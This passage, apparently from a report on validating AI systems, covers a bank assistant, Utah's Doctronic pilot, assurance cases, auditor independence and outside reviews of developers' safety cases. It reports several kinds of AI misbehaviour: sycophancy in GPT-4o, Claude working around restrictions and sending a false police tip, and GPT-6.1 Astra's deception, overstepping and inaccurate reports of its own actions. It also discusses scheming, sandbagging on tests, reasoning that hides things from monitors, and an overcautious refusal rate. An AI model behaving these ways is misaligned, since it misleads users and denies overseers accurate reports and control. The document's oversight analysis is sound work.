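The 97 percent agreement rate is inflated. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91 and wanted more information about 9, and a second physician then accepted about 6 of the 9. Because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also read the other 91 and questioned 9 percent of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83. In addition, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

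The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report to the state every month how many prescription renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must also report complaints, and any harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware". These reports may therefore miss a patient who has a bad reaction and stops taking the drug without telling anyone.

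The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, objecting that every refill requires a physician's judgement and that the state had not consulted it first. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't address the later ones, in which the AI will renew prescriptions before a physician reviews them. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that an outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because benefit is mostly measured in later stages.

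### Two failures that earlier checks missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update's test scores had looked good and that users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that informed the decision to release it measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

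A simple test would probably have caught the problem. The tester asks each question neutrally, asks it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and counts how often the answer moves towards that opinion. If the count is higher for the new version than for the old one, the update has made the model more sycophantic. The A/B test was a form of observation in use, but it missed the problem because it recorded what users liked. A bank that monitored only customer satisfaction could make the same mistake, since a customer will be pleased to hear that a fee looks unfair and that the bank will surely refund it. The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but their doubts didn't stop the release. Validators need the authority to delay a launch over a concern they can't yet quantify.

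The second case happened during testing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

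Testers could have looked for this behaviour on offline copies of websites. They would give the model a task, block the obvious way of doing it, and count how often the model found a way around the block. The delay calls for a test of the monitoring instead. Somebody makes a harmless but forbidden submission from the test environment, tells nobody, and times how long the staff take to notice. The bank can do the same by slipping a conversation with a wrong deadline into the records its reviewers read.

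### Monitoring as the main control

Breeden, who heads an international association of model risk managers, argues that continuous monitoring should replace validation before release as the main control on generative AI. A language model writes a new response for each customer, so it will receive requests that no test covered. It may also behave differently weeks after passing every check. He therefore calls validation on a single date "a necessary but insufficient condition" for reliable performance.

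Breeden overstates part of his argument when he says that language models keep learning from new data after launch, because the assistant's weights don't change until the vendor replaces the model. His point about unforeseen requests doesn't depend on this claim, and it agrees with experiments showing that test results can carry over badly to use. He still describes earlier testing as critical, and wants validators to use it partly to choose the measures that the bank will keep tracking afterwards.

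Monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, but we can calculate how much that matters. Suppose two employees read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a week and catch every error. At the bank's limit of 1 error in 1,000 conversations, they would find one a week on average. If the bank investigates whenever they find four or more in a week, an assistant at the limit will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rises to five times the limit, the alarm will go off in the first week about 74 percent of the time and within two weeks about 93 percent of the time. In each of those weeks, about 58 customers will receive a materially wrong answer.

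The bank can probably tolerate finding out about wrong fees a week later, because it can use its records to find similar conversations, correct the answers and refund customers. Wrong deadlines are worse, because the correction has to reach the customer while there is still time to dispute the charge. For an unauthorised payment or a leak of other customers' data, finding out a week later is no use, so the bank has to prevent those failures before launch by verifying permission checks and keeping the data out of reach. Monitoring suits errors that are small, visible and easy to correct. It can't replace earlier validation for the others, and the bank needs that validation anyway to decide how many customers to include in the first stage.

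Monitoring also achieves little if nobody is prepared to switch the system off. Breeden warns that companies keep malfunctioning systems running because they have nothing to replace them with. He recommends setting shutdown limits in advance and keeping a simpler alternative in use for a small share of the work. The bank could use its existing search page, which displays the relevant paragraph of the fee schedule. If 2 percent of customers always get that page, the bank knows that it works and can see whether the assistant still does better.

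### Why reviewers miss rare errors

All these stages rely on people noticing errors, and Breeden collects evidence that they are bad at noticing rare ones. People watching for infrequent events detect fewer of them as time goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A review he cites found it in air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have observed this prevalence effect in airport security screeners and in inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. People also come to trust a machine that is usually right. Medical staff have accepted wrong suggestions from automated systems, and drivers have stopped watching the road.

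None of these studies involved people checking a chatbot's replies, so they don't show how many errors the bank's reviewers would miss. But the conditions are much the same. At 1 error in 1,000 conversations, an employee might read for more than two weeks between errors. Reviewers who seldom find anything will probably miss a larger share of the errors, so in a staged release, the better the assistant is, the less a clean review proves.

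Supervisors also have doubts about relying on a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important that firms retain overall accountability. This makes it harder for a bank to treat an employee's approval as sufficient. Accountability doesn't detect errors either, but it gives senior managers a reason to pay for something that does.

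Breeden proposes having a second AI system read the conversations and send the doubtful ones to people. At the bank, a system that catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of good conversations would flag about 1,040 of the month's 50,000, and about 40 of those would contain errors. An employee who read 1,040 random conversations would come across only about one with an error. Reading the flagged conversations takes the same time, but about 1 in 26 contains an error, so the reviewer is more likely to stay alert.

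A second AI may miss the same errors as the first. Breeden thinks this happens mainly when the question is vague, such as whether a message is ethical. He proposes that people write specific statements that must be true of an acceptable message, and that the second AI check each one. For the assistant, one statement might be that every deadline in the reply matches the dispute rules. This should work for failures that someone has foreseen. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in 2025, and a list of statements written by the same people might well have left it out. The bank should therefore also have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, and plant errors among them to measure how many its reviewers catch.

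### When to validate again

If the assistant never changed, evidence from use would keep accumulating. About three employees could read 5,000 random conversations a month, or 60,000 in a year. If they caught every error and found none, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1 in 20,000, far lower than the bank had the resources to show before launch. A change to the assistant, or to the people who use it, puts some of that evidence in doubt, and how much depends on the change.

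| Change | Evidence that still holds | What the bank tests again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's new model version | The verified permission check and the tests of the search program | All answers and hand-overs, resistance to attack, and the AI judge's catch rate |
| New instructions | The same, plus what is known about the model itself | Answers and hand-overs on hidden cases, and earlier attacks |
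| New documents | Results on subjects whose text is unchanged, if the search still finds it | Questions about the changed text, and the search |
| A new tool | Most results for conversations that don't involve the tool | Tool use, permissions, and a new red-team campaign |
| New users | Results for the kinds of conversation both groups have, with new weights | The kinds of conversation that only the new users have |

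The suite can also be reused after most changes, so the second validation takes less work than the first. Suppose the vendor issues a new model version and the bank runs its 3,000 hidden test conversations through it. In 2,940 of them, the new version gives the same fees, deadlines and conditions as the old one, whose answers people have already judged correct. People then need to read only the other 60, which takes 5 hours instead of 250. This works only if the developers have never seen the cases and the comparison program doesn't overlook a missing condition. The comparison covers only the kinds of question in the suite, so the new version should also go through a short period of shadow running and close review.

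Breeden wants vendors to document version updates and notify their users, and a bank should write that requirement into its contract. The bank can also send the same 200 questions to the assistant every night. If the number of answers that differ from the night before suddenly jumps, the vendor has probably changed something. A change in what customers ask about, such as a rise in disputes, is easier to overlook because the software stays the same. The bank should therefore also track the share of conversations about each subject.

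The Doctronic pilot shows how a sensible improvement can undercut earlier evidence. The AI declined to renew 28 percent of prescriptions, and physicians considered 31 percent of those decisions overly cautious. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, about 9 of every 100 requests might change from refusals to approvals. These would be borderline cases, where a wrong approval is most likely. The 91 percent agreement rate came from a system that didn't approve them. Utah's agreement requires written approval for any amendment to the company's plan, and a change like this would be a good reason to have physicians approve every renewal again, at least for the newly approved kinds.

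## From evidence to a verdict on fitness

When the bank decides whether to launch the assistant, its validators have a verified permission check, a count of failures in test conversations, a red-team report and results from a few weeks of shadow running. No formula turns this evidence into a verdict, so the validators have to write down the exact claim the bank wants them to support, work out what must be true for it to hold, and check how much of that the evidence covers.

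### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers reach a verdict on fitness with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a strict version that several studies of AI systems have since adopted.

The case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. For the assistant, the claim could be that the present version will give card customers a materially wrong fee or deadline in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 over the next three months. The next step is to split the claim into conditions that together guarantee it. The test conversations must resemble what customers will write, the failure rate in them must be low enough, the people judging them must recognise failures, and the assistant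 must not change during that time. Each condition needs its own evidence, but test reports usually cover the failure rate in detail and leave the other three as assumptions.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose operators claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. Investigators can refute a defeater or confirm it, in which case someone has to change the system or the argument. If they can do neither, someone with the authority can accept it as a remaining doubt. Until one of these things happens, the step and any claim that depends on it have no support.

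Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters haphazardly. They propose recording, among other things, who raised each one and why, how serious it is, what risk remains after the answer, and what should reopen it. They also want to keep the arguments that lost, because a later reviewer may raise the same doubt. They have tried the format on only two systems. Four entries for the assistant might look like this:

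| Defeater | Who raised it | What could answer it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may write to the assistant differently from how they wrote in the old chat logs | Validators, reviewing the test cases | Shadow running on real questions | A shift in what customers ask about |
| The people judging replies may miss wrong fees | Validators, from research on rare errors | Errors planted among the test replies | New judges or a new scoring guide |
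| A customer can talk the assistant into promising a refund | The red team | A fix that survives new attacks | A newly published method of attack |
| The vendor may change the model | The bank's lawyers, from the contract | A duty to give notice, and nightly test questions | A notice, or a jump in changed answers |

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) built a larger case for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code, and the case concerns the risk that the agent secretly works against the company. The claim is valid for three months, and a new model version can't be used to change the code until someone has validated it. The team listed 18 defeaters, most of them still open. One was that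 the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. The team then replaced the decision to deploy the agent with an interim decision to keep investing in controls and evidence.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model, but it assumed Google's own oversight of its staff and systems, which RobotCorp would not get when it bought the model. The case also addressed only "severe harm", which they took to mean losses of over a billion dollars, far more than most customers could accept. They recommend that AI developers supply each model with a statement of the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as makers of components for cars and railways do. Such a statement would help the bank, whose validators otherwise have to find the model's weaknesses themselves.

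### Setting the limit

Another of RobotCorp's open defeaters was that nobody had derived its target of 1 in 10,000. The bank's limit of 1 in 1,000 needs a derivation too. In some industries a standard helps. ISO 26262, for example, ties the amount of assurance work on car electronics to the level of risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance work is enough.

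The bank can start with severity and volume. Its limit allows 50 material errors a month, and the average costs given earlier were 200 dollars for an error in a dispute and 10 dollars for any other. If the bank accepts 1 error in 1,000 fee conversations, it accepts an expected loss of one cent per conversation. To keep the expected loss on disputes equally low, it would need a limit of 1 in 20,000, so the single limit in the stated use is much more lenient for disputes than for fee conversations. Showing that the system meets the stricter limit would take about 60,000 error-free dispute conversations, which is a year's supply if disputes make up 10 percent of the traffic.

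The bank should also tolerate fewer errors about deadlines than about fees because a wrong deadline is harder to put right. If it committed to paying the claims of customers who missed a deadline because of the assistant, it could reasonably tolerate more of these errors.

The limit should also reflect how well employees do the job now. Suppose that during shadow running the validators check employees' answers in 3,000 conversations and find nine material errors, or 3 in 1,000. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be between about 1.4 and 5.7 in 1,000. Even at the low end, an assistant at the limit would be an improvement, and refusing to launch it would leave customers with more wrong answers. If employees made only one such error in 5,000 conversations, an assistant at the same limit would make the service worse. The comparison should also consider whether errors repeat. Employees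 tend to make different mistakes, whereas the assistant may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks a certain question, so one fault could affect hundreds of people before anybody noticed.

The manager who answers for the losses should set the limit, with the agreement of whoever controls the bank's overall risk. The developers shouldn't set it, because they know what their system can achieve. The validators should challenge the reasoning, for example by asking why disputes and fees share a limit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues add that the person who signs should be able to explain the case, predict what would happen if part of it failed, and say what they don't understand. The team has devised tests for this but has not yet given them to anyone.

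### Why the evidence doesn't average out

Suppose the bank gave each kind of evidence a mark out of 100. The permission check gets 100, the test conversations get 99.97, and the red-team test gets 70 because the attack works in 6 of 20 runs. The average of 90 is meaningless, because good results on ordinary questions don't stop a customer who knows the attack. Payzun and colleagues want validation to end in a decision to approve, approve with conditions or reject, supported by the failures found and the repairs made as well as the scores.

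Multiplying error rates is just as risky when pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose the bank relies on three checks for wrong fees: the evaluation suite, the nightly questions and a monitor that reads live replies. Each has a 10 percent chance of passing an unfit assistant. If their errors were independent, all three would pass it 0.1 percent of the time. But if the same AI judge scores all three, and a 5 percent chance that it misreads the fee schedule accounts for half of each check's error rate, all three pass the unfit assistant about 5 percent of the time. That is 50 times the rate calculated by multiplying.

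RobotCorp's case involved two claims that could fail together. Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness needed to cause severe harm, and either shortcoming would have been enough. The evidence for both claims came from the same kind of proxy test, so a model that recognised such tests and deliberately did badly could have undermined both. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rated the shared method as a high-severity defeater.

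For each pair of results, the validators should therefore ask what single fault would make both wrong. For the assistant, the likely sources of such a fault are the judge, the old chat logs and the fee schedule used as the answer key. One new check that relies on none of these, such as calling 50 customers to ask what they were told and what they were then charged, may add more evidence than another thousand test conversations.

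### Four options for the assistant

In this example, the bank planned to test 3,000 independent conversations and to accept no failures. It found one, a wrong dispute deadline. The observed failure rate is 0.03 percent, well below the limit of 0.1 percent, but the upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 0.16 percent. The assistant may well be good enough, but the test has not shown it. The red team also found a reproducible way to make the assistant promise a refund that the bank doesn't owe.

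The bank would be right to reject the assistant if no version of the use could meet the limit, or if the search page served customers equally well. Otherwise, rejecting it would leave customers with the employees' error rate, which may be higher than the assistant's.

The bank could also fix both faults and test again on fresh cases. This is the most direct option, but the repaired assistant could still fail the new test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000 after the repair, a test of 3,000 conversations has only a 37 percent chance of showing no failures, so a longer test that allows one or two failures would be better. The bank also can't keep retesting until the assistant passes, because an assistant exactly at the limit has a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

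These results don't support approving the assistant for fee questions only. The one failure concerned a dispute, and the 2,700 other conversations had no failures, but the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.11 percent, still slightly above the limit. The bank would also be choosing the subject after seeing the result. Whatever the failure had been about, the bank could have excluded that subject and been left with no failures, so a claim about fees needs its own test. The narrower use also doesn't remove the refund problem, since customers ask for refunds of fees.

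Under the last option, the assistant would handle both subjects, and an employee would approve each dispute reply before it went out. Employees would have to review 5,000 replies a month, which is work for about three people. The test found one failure in 300 dispute conversations, so the true rate could be as high as 1.6 percent, or about 80 wrong drafts a month. If employees caught 60 percent of them, about 32 would still reach customers, nearly two-thirds of the bank's whole monthly allowance. Employees may catch fewer, because almost every draft they see would be correct.

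The best choice here combines the second and third options. Employees continue to handle disputes, while the assistant drafts answers that customers don't see, so the bank keeps collecting evidence. For fees, the developers add a few lines of ordinary code that withhold any reply mentioning a refund, credit or waiver and pass the customer to an employee. The bank then runs a new test of 4,740 fee conversations, having decided beforehand to accept at most one material failure.

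### The validators' opinion

Suppose the new test finds no material failures. The validators could then write:

> **Decision.** We support using the assistant for questions about card fees, on the conditions below. We do not support the original proposal, which also covered disputes.
>
> **Claim.** For the next three months, the tested version of the assistant will give a materially wrong answer in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations about fees.
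>
> **Evidence.** We found no material failure in 4,740 fresh conversations, which puts the upper bound at 0.063 percent, or about 28 customers a month. The people judging the replies found 45 of the 50 errors we planted to test them. The limit would still hold if they caught only 64 percent of errors. We found no case of the assistant giving advice in the same conversations. It missed 1 of 600 necessary hand-overs and needlessly handed over about 4 percent of its other conversations. Both hand-over results meet the pass marks. We verified the code that denies the assistant access to payments.
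>
> **Conditions.** The assistant starts with 6 percent of customers, and employees read every conversation for the first month. After that they read 1,000 a week, and four material errors in a week suspend the service until we have investigated. All disputes go to employees. The bank honours any refund that the assistant promises.
>
> **Known limits.** We have not tested languages other than English, or customers who send images. The software fails to recognise 2 percent of disputes, so about 100 a month will reach the assistant. At the highest failure rate that our first test allows, one or two of those customers would get a wrong answer.
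>
> **Unanswered doubts.** The test cases come from old chat logs, and customers may write differently to an assistant. The red team's original attack failed in 60 further runs, and two new testers found no other attack in 40 hours each, but some wording may still get past the filter. The head of card services has accepted both doubts in writing.
>
> **Expiry.** This opinion lapses after three months, or at once if the vendor changes the model or the bank changes the assistant's instructions or tools. A change to the fee schedule requires a new test of the affected questions.

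The commitment to honour refunds addresses a doubt that more testing could hardly remove. The bank bears a small cost instead of breaking a promise to a customer, at least until the method spreads. The first unanswered doubt is the weakest part of the opinion because everything in the evidence paragraph depends on it, so employees read every conversation in the first month.

### Confidence in numbers or in words

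A manager reading this opinion may ask how sure the validators are. The upper bound doesn't measure this, because its calculation assumes that the test was sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster, who may predict sunshine and also know that such predictions come true 19 times out of 20. That rate measures how reliable the forecasting is, and an assurance case would need a similar figure for its argument.

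One way to get it is to assign a probability to each part of the argument and combine them. If the parts are independent, the probability that all are true is the product. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and its result is safe however the parts are related. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both to a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The piece had seven components. To be 95 percent confident in the claim, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component under either method, since

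0.993^7 ≈ 0.95 and 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95

They doubted that anyone could be so sure about things like how quickly staff would spot an unfamiliar attack. With more ordinary confidence in the components, between 60 and 90 percent for the main ones, the product fell to 20 percent and the cautious method gave zero. The independence assumption was also doubtful, because the same team and budget might be responsible for both detecting the attack and shutting the model down.

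Supporters of quantifying confidence think it is worth the trouble because it shows which doubt matters most and when more work would add little. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that it improved the case even though they didn't trust the final figure. It can also correct a misleading impression. Suppose the bank would be 95 percent sure that the assistant meets its limit if the test conversations resembled real ones, but is only 80 percent sure that they do. The confidence it can count on is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, which would probably surprise a manager who saw only "95 percent" in the report.

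The opposing view is that calculating such figures obscures doubt. Graydon and Holloway (2016), at NASA, showed that published methods for calculating confidence can give implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to field a critical system. Rushby (2017) said in a talk that they had examined 12 proposals, made small changes to the inventors' own examples, and got implausible results from every one.

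In both of the simple methods above, adding a component with any doubt lowers the total, so a thorough case that spells out 20 assumptions scores worse than a careless one that mentions five. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by raising the figure by hand, but the result then depends on how far they choose to raise it.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) respond with a method that makes dependence explicit and, they say, avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. It uses Fréchet bounds, the highest and lowest values a combined probability can take when nobody knows how its parts are related. If two checks each miss 10 percent of unfit assistants, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. If the checks were independent, it would be 1 percent, but the bank can claim that figure only if it can explain why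 the checks would fail for different reasons. Using bounds removes the false precision, but someone still has to supply the 10 percent figure for each check.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and others, grades evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because its pieces overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby wanted confidence to reflect the number and seriousness of the defeaters that assessors had considered and eliminated. That is a sensible habit but a poor measure of confidence, since a team can raise a dozen trivial ones and answer them all.

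The bank can use numbers for things it can count, such as wrong fees or planted errors. But any probability that old chat logs are a good guide to a new assistant would be a guess, because nobody can count how often that turns out to be true. It is better to state the doubt in words, say what would happen if it proved right, and name the person who accepted it. The 76 percent figure is still useful in discussion because it shows the manager how much depends on a guess.

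### A refusal: GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes decide not to release a model after testing it. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to report its actions accurately.

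Those faults would weaken other evidence about the model too. If an agent misreports its actions or its reasons for them, a validator can't rely on its record of what it did or its answers about why. In an assurance case, this one defeater would apply to many steps at once, and a good score on coding or science would not offset it.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision seems to have been easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

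The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied stopped one. But the refusal is much weaker evidence that the models OpenAI does release are fit for use, because OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had fallen short.

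## What independence adds: outside reviews and testing

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra itself, but outsiders can also review or test a system. Reviewers can be independent in one respect but not another. For example, the bank's validators did not build the assistant, but they may report to the manager who wants to launch it.

| Independent of | What this protects against | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
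| The builders | People overlook faults in their own work because they share the assumptions behind it | Use validators who had no part in the design |
| The business that wants approval | Pressure to meet a launch date or soften a finding | Have validators report to the head of risk |
| The vendor's money | A reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient | Choose and pay outside testers itself |
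| The vendor's evidence | The vendor can choose which results a reviewer sees | Run its own tests, and ask the vendor for its failures too |

A bank that buys a foundation model will find the last two hardest to secure. For example, MLCommons (2026), an industry association, announced a programme for assessing the reliability of AI systems. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which sell such systems. The programme's results may still be right, but a bank that relies on them should know who supports the work.

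### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Strong evidence that pay affects what reviewers report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different arrangement that the researchers tried with the regulator.

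Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They left 240 on the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

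Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often just below it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. The new system reduced the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

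The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest audits changed plants' behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on them, which is also why effective challenge requires influence.

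Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries, and that over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors.

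The lesson about incentives should apply to AI testing, since a firm that depends on a vendor for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because every chimney gives a reading that a second engineer can compare with the first, while the assistant rarely makes material errors. If its rate of material errors were exactly at the limit and a second firm rejudged 600 of the bank's 3,000 test conversations, there would be a 55 percent chance that those 600 contained no material error. A careless first firm would then look accurate, because the sample would contain no errors for it to have missed. To check its testers, the bank has to plant errors or compare the testers' counts of something more common, such as needless hand-overs.

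### An outside review of a safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Each worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months on the review. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

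The reviewers began by studying how safety cases work. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's, to avoid groupthink. Next they examined what the claim covered and whether each step followed from the one before. Two members took separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also described the system as best it could and made its own list of ways the system could cause harm. Some members checked whether the cited research supported the case, while others looked for counter-examples. Finally, the team wrote three arguments for why the case might not justify using the model. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, because its developers would naturally have looked for reasons to think it safe.

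Some of the main problems were in the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold before judging the claim. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and filters. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

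One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated 2 billion dollars or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. Neither failure required stealth, because someone had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed. Knight Capital is the weaker example, since its loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of a billion dollars. Both failures were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have done the same unnoticed, but the CrowdStrike failure still refutes the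 premise as DeepMind worded it.

The reviewers also found limited variety in the eleven tasks DeepMind had used to measure situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could finish the task only by changing a configuration file. A model that fails one of these may well fail the other eight for the same reason, just as the assistant may fail every paraphrase of one question. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on such tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in real use.

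These findings show that the published argument was incomplete, but they don't show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard a release would require. They said the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing the case. The review alone took three months, which is a problem because DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for successor models released within about four months.

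### Reviews with access to the developer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had far more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the reviewers read the full report, including passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and a critique by an internal Anthropic team. They asked the company to confirm a written list of assumptions, then interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's answers, though they had hoped to interview more.

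One of METR's questions exposed an error. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave out what a monitor looks for. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, and testing the model's answers probably would not have revealed it. METR's list of objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low.

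METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

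METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its entry-level researchers, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could give was that the model was unlikely to do this work within three months, with "unlikely" defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

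METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did months of public use without credible reports of such automation. A reviewer with only the vendor's evidence could have said only that the case was unproven.

Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either 2026 review, though it did not. Readers who see only the reviews a vendor allows may get too favourable a picture. However, METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants vendors' control over publication to be limited to removing confidential details. It seems to have achieved this in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence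 METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

### Singapore's pairing of companies and testers

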